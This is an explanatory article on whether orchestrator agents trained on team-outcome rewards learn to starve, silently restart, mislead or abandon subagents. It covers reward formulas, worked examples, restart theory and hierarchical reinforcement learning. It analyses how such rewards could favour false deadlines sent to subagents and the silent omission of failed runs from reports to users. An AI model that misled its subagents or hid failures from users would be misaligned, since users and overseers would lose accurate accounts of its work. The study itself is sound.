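# How orchestrator agents treat failing or costly subagents when only the team's result is rewarded

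## Orchestrators, subagents and rewards for the whole team

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as web search or a code interpreter, in a loop until it finishes a task. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, delegates parts of it to other agents, called subagents, and combines their results. This suits work that splits into independent pieces. By late 2026, one orchestrator could coordinate more than a thousand subagents.

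Developers can train an orchestrator by rewarding only the team's final result. This reward is simple to compute and leaves the orchestrator free to find ways of working that no engineer thought of, some of which may be bad. For example, if a subagent fails or costs too much, the orchestrator might withhold budget or information from it, restart it without telling anyone, mislead it, or abandon it. Few researchers have directly tested whether orchestrators learn these habits, so most of the evidence comes from work done for other purposes.

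### One research task from start to finish

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the orchestrator behind the Research feature of Claude, the company's AI model. In one test, the task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. An orchestrator with subagents found the answer, while a single agent searching step by step failed to.

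The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first plans by estimating how hard the question is and how many subagents it needs. It saves the plan to an external memory because the system cuts off the lead agent's context, the text a model can draw on at any moment, at 200,000 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. The lead agent then starts three to five subagents in parallel and writes each one a delegation message setting out its task, context and limits. For the board-member question, each message might assign a batch of companies.

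Anthropic's engineers found that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries to its task. When an early version of the lead agent wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent researched the automotive chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

The lead agent then waits while each subagent runs its own searches, evaluates the results and returns its findings. In the system as Anthropic described it, the lead agent cannot steer subagents while they work, the subagents cannot coordinate with one another, and one slow search can delay the whole team. Once the whole batch has finished, the lead agent combines the findings and decides whether to send out another batch. When it has enough information, it stops, and a separate agent adds citations before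 the answer goes to the user.

OpenAI describes much the same setup for its own models, in which a primary agent delegates work to subagents that run in parallel, then synthesizes their output.

Anthropic's engineers shaped their lead agent's behavior mainly by rewriting its prompt. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries, so the engineers added effort rules to the prompt: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. How this lead agent treats its subagents is therefore weak evidence about what agents learn from an outcome reward.

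### What a subagent sees

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a subagent to an instruction, a context, a set of tools and an underlying model, all of which the orchestrator chooses. The subagent works from that instruction and context alone, and it can use only those tools. It does not see the user's original request, other subagents' findings or the team's remaining budget unless the orchestrator passes them on. It also cannot find out on its own whether another subagent has the same job.

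The orchestrator also has a limited view of the subagent's work. It typically gets back a short summary, any files or references the subagent produced, and error messages if the run failed, but it does not read every step in between.

There is good reason to limit what a subagent is given, since irrelevant text distracts a model and fills up its context. But Ruan and colleagues also warn against omitting information the subagent critically needs. The subagent cannot check its instructions against anything else, so it relies on the orchestrator to include that information. Some products are less restrictive. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an "agent teams" mode in which the workers share a task list.

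### How one score trains many decisions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the internal parameters that determine its output) to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. Nobody has to supply the right sequence of choices. For an orchestrator, the choices include how many subagents to start, what to write to each, how long to wait and which results to use.

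A score of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of how researchers train teams of language models, reports that most of the multi-agent papers it covers start from a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the group. In its standard form, attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

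$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose an orchestrator answers the board-member question four times, twice correctly (reward 1) and twice wrongly (reward 0). The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct attempts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The algorithm then makes every decision in the correct attempts more likely and every one in the wrong attempts less likely. If the orchestrator gave a subagent a false deadline during a correct attempt, that message gets the same +1 as the search plan that found the answer.

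Training will sometimes reinforce and sometimes discourage a habit that doesn't affect success. Over many tasks these effects should roughly cancel, but slowly. Zhang points out that a single decision's contribution becomes harder to tell from noise as runs get longer and more decisions share one final reward. Working out which agents or decisions deserved the reward is called credit assignment, and researchers have developed a range of methods for it.

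The simplest team reward is the outcome-only reward, $R$, which depends only on the team's final result. For instance, *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) has a root agent start copies of itself to work on sub-tasks, and trains them all by reinforcement learning under one global task reward. The copies share the root agent's weights, so they learn along with it. In other systems, only the orchestrator learns. Moonshot AI's Kimi Agent Swarm, for example, keeps its subagents frozen (their weights do not change) while the orchestrator trains.

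The cost-adjusted reward subtracts a price for what the team used:

$$R - \lambda C$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the run and $\lambda$ sets how much each unit of cost lowers the reward. Ruan and colleagues state an objective of this form as an aim, with a cost that can include tokens, tool calls, delay or money, but their own orchestrator learned by imitating expert runs and having its prompt automatically revised. If $\lambda = 0.05$ per dollar, a subagent that costs $4 lowers the reward by 0.2, so it is worth using only if it raises the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points.

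The cost term also gives correct attempts different rewards. Under the outcome-only reward, four correct attempts score the same and provide no training signal. Under the cost-adjusted reward, the attempt with the lowest cost scores highest, and training reinforces whatever the orchestrator did in it, including whatever lowered its cost. Neither formula has a term for writing an accurate delegation message or telling the user that a subagent failed.

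### Failing and costly subagents

A subagent can fail in five ways that matter here. It can return a false or unusable result, get stuck, finish late, refuse the task, or return nothing. Early Anthropic agents, for example, got stuck searching endlessly for sources that did not exist. The orchestrator can easily notice when a subagent returns nothing, but a confident wrong answer may look just like a right one in a summary.

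A costly subagent uses a lot of tokens, money or waiting time, but it may be doing excellent work. Anthropic found that its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while its single agents used about four times as many. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. An orchestrator that economises on its subagents may well make the team perform worse.

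A subagent can also fail because the orchestrator gave it a task it couldn't do. For example, a subagent told to search the web can't find something that exonly exists in a company's Slack messages, but the result looks to the orchestrator like the subagent's failure.

### Four behaviours and their legitimate twins

To tell good treatment from bad, an observer needs the orchestration trace, the full record of which subagents the orchestrator started, instructed, waited for, used, stopped and reported. Zhang represents this trace as a graph whose links show which event led to which. Each of the four behaviours leaves evidence in the trace, but each also resembles a legitimate one that an orchestrator should be free to use.

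| Behaviour | What an observer would see | Legitimate twin |
|---|---|---|
| Starving | The orchestrator gives a subagent too little work, budget, context or tools to show what it can do. | Reallocating budget: the subagent gets a fair attempt, and the orchestrator moves resources in response to the result. |
| Silent restart | The orchestrator discards a run and starts another without telling the user or recording why. | Retrying openly: the orchestrator makes the same second attempt, and records and reports the first one's failure. |
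| Misleading | A delegation message contradicts what the orchestrator has reason to think true, or leaves out a fact the subagent needs. | Giving only the context needed: the omitted material has no bearing on the subtask. |
| Abandonment | The orchestrator stops waiting for a subagent, or never reads its result, and nothing in the trace ends or accounts for the work. | Ending a run cleanly: the orchestrator stops the subagent, keeps anything usable and notes what is missing. |

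Both sides of a row often describe the same action. For example, an orchestrator that gives up on a subagent after ten minutes ends the run cleanly if it stops the subagent and mentions the gap. It abandons the run if it writes the final answer without mentioning the gap while the subagent is still working.

An observer can identify these behaviors without judging what the orchestrator intended. Misleading comes closest to requiring that judgment, because it depends on what the orchestrator had reason to think, but the observer can check that against the text in the orchestrator's context. If a search result there gives one figure and the delegation message gives another, the mismatch is visible. Starving is harder to establish from a single trace, because "too little" depends on what the subtask required. One could test for it by rerunning the subagent with a larger budget to see whether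 it succeeds.

Ordinary software can produce similar patterns without any learning. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes a Claude Code feature in which Claude writes a script and a separate program runs it, starting subagents as the script directs. If the user stops a subagent, or it hits an error it cannot recover from, the script receives an empty value instead of a result. The documentation's sample script, which searches a set of files for missing login checks, ends with a line that deletes the empty values. If a file's checker crashes, that line drops the file from the returned results without notice, which is close to abandonment, although the user can open a progress view and look at each agent. The built-in research workflow instead lists a claim as unverified in the final report when its checking agents cannot check it. Anyone who wants to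 attribute a dropped subagent to training therefore has to find out first whether the orchestrator, a script or the surrounding software dropped it.

### Systems in use in 2026

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that models trained to start and manage other agents would replace hand-written coordination prompts. Multi-agent systems have grown in scale since then, but it is unclear how far training has replaced prompting because most developers do not disclose it.

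Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* calls the model the company's strongest lead agent and reports that in testing it coordinated hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. Scripted workflows in Claude Code use dozens to hundreds of agents per run. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how one developer used them to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into another programming language. Hundreds of agents worked in parallel, with two reviewers on each file, and produced roughly 750,000 lines of code. Anthropic doesn't say on these pages whether it trained the coordination itself. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports the company's statement that Claude Opus 5 delegates better without being told to. Something in training presumably caused that, but Anthropic has disclosed little about how it built the model.

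OpenAI's ordinary products run smaller teams. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the model's "ultra" setting coordinates four agents by default, and the company also tested 16. The setting raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, from 88.8% to 91.9%, but used more tokens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026), outside developers can cap the number of subagents that run at once, and the sample code sets the cap at three. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that led to successful output. That is an outcome reward, but the account does not show that it covered decisions about subagents.

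The largest run on record is also OpenAI's, though it fits the pattern least well. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 concurrent agents worked on its solution to the problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens of output. They could communicate within their group, and OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas from one group to another. People therefore did much of the orchestrating, and OpenAI does not say whether it trained the agents to coordinate.

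In *Agent Swarm*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a system that runs up to 300 subagents and makes over 4,000 tool calls on a single task. Zhang considers the system's first version the best public example of an orchestrator whose developer says it trained the coordination by reinforcement learning. That version was released in January 2026 with the Kimi K2.5 model and ran up to 100 subagents. The larger figures came with the later K2.6 model, and Zhang treats them as a report of scale, not as evidence that Moonshot AI changed the training objective.

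## What an outcome-only reward pays for: a worked example

Suppose an orchestrator has given part of a task to a subagent, which is now stuck. If the team completes that part, its answer is right and it receives a reward of 1. Otherwise it receives 0. There is time for one more attempt. Letting the stuck subagent continue has a 0.5 chance of success and uses 2 more units, where a unit could be a dollar or a fixed number of tokens. Starting a replacement has a 0.7 chance but uses 5 units, because the replacement has to redo the early work. With these numbers, which are made up for illustration, we can calculate which option each kind of reward favors.

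### Continue, replace or give up

The cost-adjusted reward subtracts $\lambda$ for every unit the team uses. From this point on, continuing earns $0.5 - 2\lambda$ on average and replacing earns $0.7 - 5\lambda$. Replacing is better when

$$0.7 - 5\lambda > 0.5 - 2\lambda, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \lambda < \frac{0.2}{3} \approx 0.067$$

Above that price, continuing is better. The orchestrator can also give up and answer without the missing part, which earns 0 and costs nothing more.

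| Choice | Average reward at $\lambda = 0$ | At $\lambda = 0.05$ | At $\lambda = 0.1$ | At $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Replace | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Give up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column for $\lambda = 0$ shows the outcome-only reward. Replacing the subagent would be the best choice in that column even if the replacement's cost were a thousand times higher. An outcome-only reward therefore gives an orchestrator no reason to cut off a subagent for its high cost, unless the system also limits time or tokens. Penalizing cost does give it a reason, and giving up becomes the best choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25. The formula gives the same reward whether the orchestrator gives up by ending the run cleanly or by abandoning the subagent.

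The units that the stuck subagent has already used don't affect which choice is best. If it has used 20, then at $\lambda = 0.05$ every choice earns 1 less in total, so their order stays the same. Past effort matters only as evidence of whether the subagent will finish. A subagent that has run for a long time without finishing may be less likely to finish, which would lower the 0.5.

If there is time for two attempts and the orchestrator can tell when the subagent has failed, it can let the subagent continue and replace it only if it fails. This succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and uses 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 units on average, so it beats immediate replacement however heavily those units are weighted.

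Restarting runs flagged by a good failure detector can still lower the success rate if fresh runs rarely succeed. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, consider an alarm that catches 90% of runs that would fail and wrongly flags 10% of runs that would succeed. Half of all runs would succeed if left alone, and every alarm triggers a restart. If a fresh run has a chance $p$ of succeeding within the remaining budget, the alarm changes the success rate by $0.5p - 0.05$. It lowers the rate by 5 percentage points if fresh runs never succeed, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

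### When restarting is faster

Now suppose half of all runs finish in 1 step and the other half take 100. Waiting for each run to finish takes (1 + 100) / 2 = 50.5 steps on average. Restarting any run that hasn't finished after 1 step takes an average of only 2, because each new run has an even chance of finishing in 1 step. A subagent that is still running after 1 step needs 99 more, so the orchestrator should drop it and start a new one, even though the first would eventually succeed.

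An outcome-only reward does not depend directly on speed, but it favors these restarts if the task has a time limit. With a limit of 10 steps, waiting succeeds half the time. With a restart after every step, the task fails only if ten runs in a row are slow, which happens about once in a thousand tasks.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out the best restart schedules for programs whose running time is random but whose answer is always correct. If the user knows how the running times are distributed, the best schedule restarts after the same number of steps each time, or never. For a user who knows nothing about them, the paper gives a universal schedule of many short runs and occasional longer ones: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2 steps and so on. Its average time exceeds that of the best schedule by at most a logarithmic factor, and no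 other schedule chosen without knowing the distribution can guarantee much better. In the example, the universal schedule takes about 2.2 steps on average.

The theorem assumes that runs are independent and that a restart loses nothing. Agents often break both assumptions. If an agent retries with its failed attempt still in context, the old mistakes can cause new ones, and *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) proves that a clean restart is more likely to succeed when they do. But a clean restart can also discard useful work. When *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) tested restarts on coding agents, starting from scratch added only 0.2 percentage points to the success rate, while offering the new run the previous run's edits added 5.2. A restart can also repeat actions that already affected the outside world. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that an agent retrying a timed-out tool call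 may duplicate its effects. If the call was a payment, the user could pay twice.

The theorem is also about average running time, not the chance of finishing within a fixed budget. Jain and Vedam show that for any restart time shorter than the budget, never restarting is better under some distribution of running times. If every run takes 100 steps, for example, an orchestrator that restarts after each step never gets an answer. In their tests, a restart time chosen for one model cut another model's success rate by 42 percentage points.

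### Starving a good subagent through bad luck

An orchestrator that uses the same subagents for many tasks also has to learn which of them are good. A subagent that succeeds 80% of the time fails both of its first two trials 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the orchestrator then stops calling it, the orchestrator never learns that the subagent usually succeeds. Among 100 equally good subagents, it would drop about four this way.

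In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it and gets results that correct the mistake, but a learner that underrates an option avoids it and gets no such results. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the argument to learners that choose a disfavored option less often without dropping it. An orchestrator could therefore undervalue a subagent even while continuing to use it.

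Suppose an orchestrator tries two subagents once each, then always calls the one with the higher observed success rate. One succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%. There is a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance that the better one fails its trial and the worse one succeeds. The better one's observed rate is then zero, and the other's can never fall to zero, so the orchestrator never calls the better subagent again. It loses an average of 0.2 successes on every later task.

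The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option in order to learn about it. A standard method, called upper confidence bound (UCB), gives each option the score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

and chooses the highest. Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the option's success rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has tried it, $t$ is the total number of trials and $c$ sets how much the learner explores. The second term grows while an option goes unused. Take $c = 1$ and a subagent that has failed both of its trials. Once its rival has succeeded in 6 of 10 trials, the neglected subagent scores 1.11 against the rival's 1.10 and gets another chance.

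Language models do not reliably explore like this on their own. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted models to repeatedly delegate arithmetic questions to one of two peers, and showed them each peer's record. The models often settled on one peer within a few rounds. When the peers' success rates were 60% and 40%, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up favoring the worse one in half of the runs. Including the UCB formula in its prompt cut this to 23%, and giving it the calculated scores cut it to zero. The researchers only prompted these models, so starving can happen without any training on delegation.

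An outcome-only reward may not fix this, because the benefit of trying a doubtful subagent often comes in a later task. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) studies a series of learners who each make a few decisions, see all earlier results and care only about their own score. Each learner may explore a little for its own benefit, but together they can still permanently give up on the better option. An orchestrator that keeps notes on its subagents but earns a separate reward for each task is in much the same position. Penalizing cost makes exploring even less attractive.

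### Why reporting and cleaning up earn nothing

Suppose the orchestrator replaces the stuck subagent and gets the right answer. Its outcome-only reward is 1 whether or not it tells the user about the failed run. Stopping the old subagent doesn't raise the reward either, and leaving it running might even help, since it could still return something useful. A penalty for resource use gives the orchestrator a reason to stop the old subagent, but only if the system keeps counting that use after the team has answered.

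If the reward includes a deduction for each token, reporting the restart earns slightly less than staying silent. Group relative policy optimisation, which compares several attempts at the same task, can magnify this difference. Suppose four correct attempts would earn equal rewards, except that one includes a short report that slightly lowers its reward. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the attempt with the report gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58, however small the deduction. In practice, attempts use different amounts of work for many other reasons, which would usually outweigh the deduction for a sentence. A grader that marks down answers for mentioning a failure would do more harm. At $\lambda = 0.05$, a penalty of 0.05 is as large as the deduction for a whole unit of work.

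If a reward neither favors nor discourages admitting failure, training can leave how often a model does so to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained 20 versions of a small model on an arithmetic puzzle, rewarding only correct solutions. The starting model already admitted failure sometimes. After training, the versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Ten admitted failure more often than the starting model and ten less often, so outcome-only training did not push consistently towards silence.

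One consistent pressure discouraged models from admitting failure. A model that admits failure has usually failed, so the admission shares the attempt's negative advantage. Feng and colleagues found this in all 517 groups of attempts where it could occur. In a small pilot, when they shielded admissions from the negative advantage, the share of failures admitted rose by 19 percentage points on average.

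The experiment involved a single model reporting its own mistakes, so it is only indirect evidence about silent restarts. If an orchestrator reports a restart and the team still succeeds, training reinforces the report. But if restarts happen mostly on tasks the team goes on to fail, reports of them will appear mostly in low-scoring attempts, and training will tend to discourage reporting.

### When a false deadline pays

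Now suppose that the stuck subagent has an hour left, but the orchestrator tells it that it has ten minutes. This raises its chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, perhaps because it stops following dead ends. An outcome-only reward reinforces the false message. If half of a large group of attempts include it, those attempts get an average advantage of about +0.05 and the truthful ones get about −0.05. The difference is small compared with the random variation between attempts. The gap in success rates would reach twice its standard error only after around 800 attempts of each kind, which a long training run could include.

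Information about time can considerably affect an agent's results. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer under a time limit. For one model, truthful updates on the remaining time raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. Vaguer signs of urgency sometimes worked better than an exact countdown, although the effects varied between models. These were prompted agents receiving accurate information, so the experiment does not show that a false deadline would help or that an orchestrator would learn to give one.

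A penalty on resource use could reinforce false urgency even if the urgency did not improve accuracy. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that nearly all the models it tested used fewer tokens when a prompt sounded urgent, and were about as accurate as before on the easier tasks. If a false deadline reduces resource use by one unit at $\lambda = 0.05$ without affecting success, it adds 0.05 to the reward. But an honest request to be brief might reduce it just as much, and then both messages would receive the same reward.

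### When honesty pays

The same rewards sometimes favor telling the truth, most simply when a false deadline makes the work worse. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites research showing that reasoning models under time pressure can stop thinking too early and answer incorrectly. If the false deadline lowers the subagent's chance of success from 0.50 to 0.45, an outcome-only reward discourages the lie. A cost-adjusted reward with $\lambda = 0.05$ still favors the lie if hurrying saves more than one unit of cost.

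Subagents can also check what the orchestrator tells them, for instance by looking up the time limit. Suppose a subagent that catches the lie wastes effort double-checking its other instructions, and then succeeds only 40% of the time. The lie now raises the average success rate only if the subagent catches it less than a third of the time. At exactly one third, the average success rate is 0.55 × 2/3 + 0.40 × 1/3 = 0.50, the same as when the orchestrator tells the truth.

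A lie can also reduce success on later tasks if the agents keep working together. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) studied agents that played a series of games together with a limited budget for checking on teammates. They checked less as their teammates proved reliable, and more again after a teammate failed. An orchestrator that loses a subagent's trust might therefore have to spend resources on extra checking. The subagent might also start ignoring real deadlines. If that lowered success by 0.02 on each later task, the loss over three tasks would exceed the 0.05 that the lie gained.

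This only works if the subagent remembers the lie and the orchestrator's reward covers the later tasks. Subagents that see only the delegation message cannot learn that a particular orchestrator lies. Checking protects them better, though the reward would still favor any lies they miss.

### Would training find these strategies?

The example can show which strategies earn more, but not whether real training finds them. The orchestrator does not know the 0.5 and the 0.7, and the true values can be hard to estimate. Jain and Vedam compared continuing with restarting at 103 points across a set of programming tasks, with five attempts per task, and checked every result externally. No comparison gave a clear answer under their conservative statistical test. An orchestrator in training can learn from far more attempts, but only if what it learns about one task carries over to others.

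Training also can't reinforce something the orchestrator never does. If a model writes a false deadline once in 100,000 messages, a training run with 10,000 messages will probably not include one. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that some algorithms of the broad type used to train orchestrators can, with bad luck, settle on an inferior action and never try the others again. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) traces the problem to a model learning only from actions it chooses itself, and suggests making sure it tries every action often enough. The same effect could keep an orchestrator truthful when lying would bring more reward, or keep it denying resources to a subagent that would have raised its reward.

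Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025, *When Greedy Wins*) studied how training affects exploration. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to choose repeatedly among five options with random payoffs. Training on the payoffs raised its average reward over 300 choices from 0.79 to 1.01. But in 4.7% of the test runs (only 3 of 64), the trained model never chose the best option in the second half. This happened equally often with UCB and never with the untrained model. A version rewarded for copying UCB's choices gave up on the best option in 6 runs. It had learned a formula in which an option's score no longer rises while the option goes unused, so one that started badly might never be tried again. The options were not subagents, and there were no messages to write or failures to report, so the result bears only on starving.

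## Managers and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers trained one learner to direct another long before language models could delegate. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager chooses goals or skills and a worker carries them out. Most of these managers learned from the reward for the whole task, so their behavior came from training rather than a prompt. But they didn't write messages and had no user to report to. This work provides evidence mainly about starving, less about abandonment and misleading, and hardly any about silent restarts.

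### Rewarding workers for obedience

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) proposed a hierarchy in which each manager rewards its worker only for reaching the goal the manager set, whether or not the larger task succeeds. Under this rule, a subagent that correctly listed its batch of board members would earn its reward even if the orchestrator then made mistakes in the combined list. Workers can therefore become competent while their managers are still giving poor orders.

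A second rule limits what each level knows. The worker doesn't know what goal its manager is pursuing, and higher managers don't see how the levels below carried out an order. A manager does learn whether the worker reached its assigned goal and at what cost.

Dayan and Hinton tested the system in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they repeatedly split into quarters. The manager of each area told the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search within the current area. It updated its estimates only when every level below had carried out its orders, so disobedience didn't count for or against an order. The feudal system was slower than an ordinary learner at first, but later learned much faster. The same happened after they moved the goal. They barely tuned the learning, so the size of the advantage means little.

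These managers had only one worker available at a time, so they couldn't deprive one of resources to favor another. They could give impossible orders, such as searching for the goal in the wrong region, so the system needed a time-out. The time-out returned control to the manager and left nothing running.

A maze worker can obey an order to go south without knowing the reason, so hiding the reason need not mislead the worker, though it can look that way. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that a worker who knew the higher goal could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. They accept this loss because a worker that had to consider every higher goal would face a learning problem as large as the whole task. An orchestrator faces a similar trade-off when it decides how much context to give its subagents.

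In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies*, Ahilan and Dayan (2019) later rewarded several workers acting at the same time for reaching goals set by a manager. When the manager had an adequate set of goals to choose from, this worked and scaled better than giving every agent the same reward. Separate rewards also avoid rewarding a lazy agent, which contributes almost nothing, for its teammates' success.

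### Skills that disappear

Another approach gives the manager a set of skills, called options, to choose from. Each option specifies where it can start, how to act while it runs, and how likely it is to stop in each situation. The manager picks an option, lets it run until it stops, then picks again.

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how to learn both the skills and their stopping rules from the task reward alone. Whether an option $\omega$ should continue in situation $s$ depends on its advantage:

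$$A(s,\omega) = Q(s,\omega) - V(s)$$

Here $Q(s,\omega)$ is the expected future reward if the option continues, and $V(s)$ is the expected future reward if the manager chooses again. Training makes stopping more likely when the advantage is negative and less likely when it is positive. In the earlier example of a stuck subagent, continuing earned 0.5 on average under an outcome-only reward, and replacing the subagent earned 0.7. If the manager would always choose the replacement, the advantage is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so training makes stopping more likely.

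If the manager always picks the best option, $V(s)$ equals the value of that option. The advantage is then zero for the best option and negative for every other one, so training often raises the probability of stopping but never lowers it. Constant switching doesn't necessarily reduce the task reward, because an agent can in principle solve any of these tasks by choosing one action at a time.

Bacon and colleagues found that their options became shorter during training on Atari video games. They added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option nearly as good as the best one would keep running. With this margin, the system outscored a standard learner without options in three of four games. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found in *When Waiting is not an Option* that without any such correction, the stopping probability quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step.

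Options can also collapse in the opposite direction. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) points out that option-critic methods often learn one option that runs for the whole episode. An option's policy improves only while that option is running, so one that does better early on can leave the others little chance to improve. A swarm of language models can similarly collapse into a single agent doing all the work.

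Both collapses resemble starving, because the other options get too little work when one option does everything, and no option has time to finish anything when each ends after one step. A stopped option returns control and leaves nothing running, so the single-step collapse is not abandonment.

The comparison with starving has limits too. Options start out untrained, so a neglected one may have no skills to leave unused, whereas a language-model subagent can already do a lot. Both collapses can also happen without the option failing or being too costly. The experiments show that rewarding results alone may not preserve a useful division of labor, but they don't show that managers learn to cut off struggling workers.

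### Charging for a switch

Harb and colleagues addressed the single-step collapse by charging the agent a deliberation cost, $\eta$, each time it switches options. The agent maximizes

$$Q - \eta D$$

where $D$ is the expected number of switches, with later ones counting for less. Training now favors stopping only if $A + \eta$ is negative, which means that choosing afresh must be better by more than $\eta$. For the stuck subagent, replacement is better by 0.2, so any deliberation cost above 0.2 would keep the subagent running.

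A large penalty on all work, as in the cost-adjusted reward, favors giving up. If the penalty is on switching subagents instead, a large one favors keeping the current subagent, even if it is making no progress.

In the game Amidar, the player moves around a grid. Options trained with a deliberation cost ended mainly at intersections, where the player has to choose a direction. The table shows final scores in four games for a version of the method that considers only the immediate cost of a switch.

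| Deliberation cost | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

A moderate cost worked best in all four games. Results were more erratic when the agent also accounted for the cost of later switches. For example, it scored zero in Hero at a cost of 0.005 but 8,700 in Asterix at 0.025. Harb and colleagues list one score per setting without error ranges, so some of the variation may be noise.

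*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) replaces the fixed cost with one that the agent learns for each situation and option. An orchestrator might also benefit from a cost that varies, since replacing a subagent after an hour of useful work usually loses more than replacing it after a minute.

### Rewriting past orders

Nachum and colleagues built a system called HIRO, in which the manager sets goals instead of choosing from a list of skills. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot. At regular intervals, the manager requests a change in the position of the robot's body and limbs, and the worker's reward depends on how close it gets:

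$$r = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the current position, $g_t$ is the requested change and $s_{t+1}$ is the position after the worker's next action. The manager learns from the task reward. In the navigation tasks, that reward depends on the robot's distance from the target at every step, so it isn't based strictly on the outcome.

Because the manager and worker learn at the same time, old records become misleading. Suppose the manager asks for a move of five meters north, but an untrained worker moves two meters east. If the manager later trains on this record, it will learn that asking for north leads east, even though the worker has since improved.

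HIRO's training algorithm therefore replaces the old goal with whichever of ten candidates would make the current worker most likely to repeat the same actions. The candidates are the original goal, the change that actually happened, and eight random goals near that change. In this example, the replacement goal might be to move two meters east.

After training, the robot reached its target in 99% of attempts at a maze, 92% at a task that required pushing a block out of the way, and 66% at a task that required pushing a block into a gap to make a bridge. A single policy with no manager made almost no progress. HIRO without the rewriting still did quite well in some tasks, but significantly worse in the two block-pushing tasks.

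Rewriting an order after the fact doesn't mislead the worker, which learns from separate records that keep the original goals. Rewriting also keeps failures early in training from counting against a worker that has since improved. This could help with the hot stove effect, where early bad luck leads a learner to avoid a good option. However, anyone auditing an orchestrator would need the unedited trace, because the rewritten one can hide a worker's failure to do what the manager asked.

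Nachum and colleagues also tried training the worker first, then freezing it while the manager learned. This avoids outdated records, since a frozen worker's behavior doesn't change. Freezing the worker helped in a simple task, gathering apples while avoiding bombs, but hurt in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed to keep learning. Orchestrators with frozen subagents are similarly limited to working around weaknesses that the subagents can't overcome.

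### Testing whether a worker can reach the goal

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents hierarchical actor-critic, a method that trains the manager as if its worker were already perfect. When the worker misses a subgoal, the algorithm records the state the worker reached as the subgoal the manager set. The manager gets −1 for each subgoal that doesn't complete the task and 0 for one that does, so it learns to complete the task with as few subgoals as possible.

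These records contain only goals that the worker reached. The manager therefore never learns that other goals are too far away, and it may mistakenly value them highly. Levy and colleagues corrected this by testing 30% of the goals. During a test, the worker follows its current policy without the random variation it otherwise uses to explore. If it doesn't reach the goal within its limit of $H$ attempts, the manager gets a penalty of $-H$.

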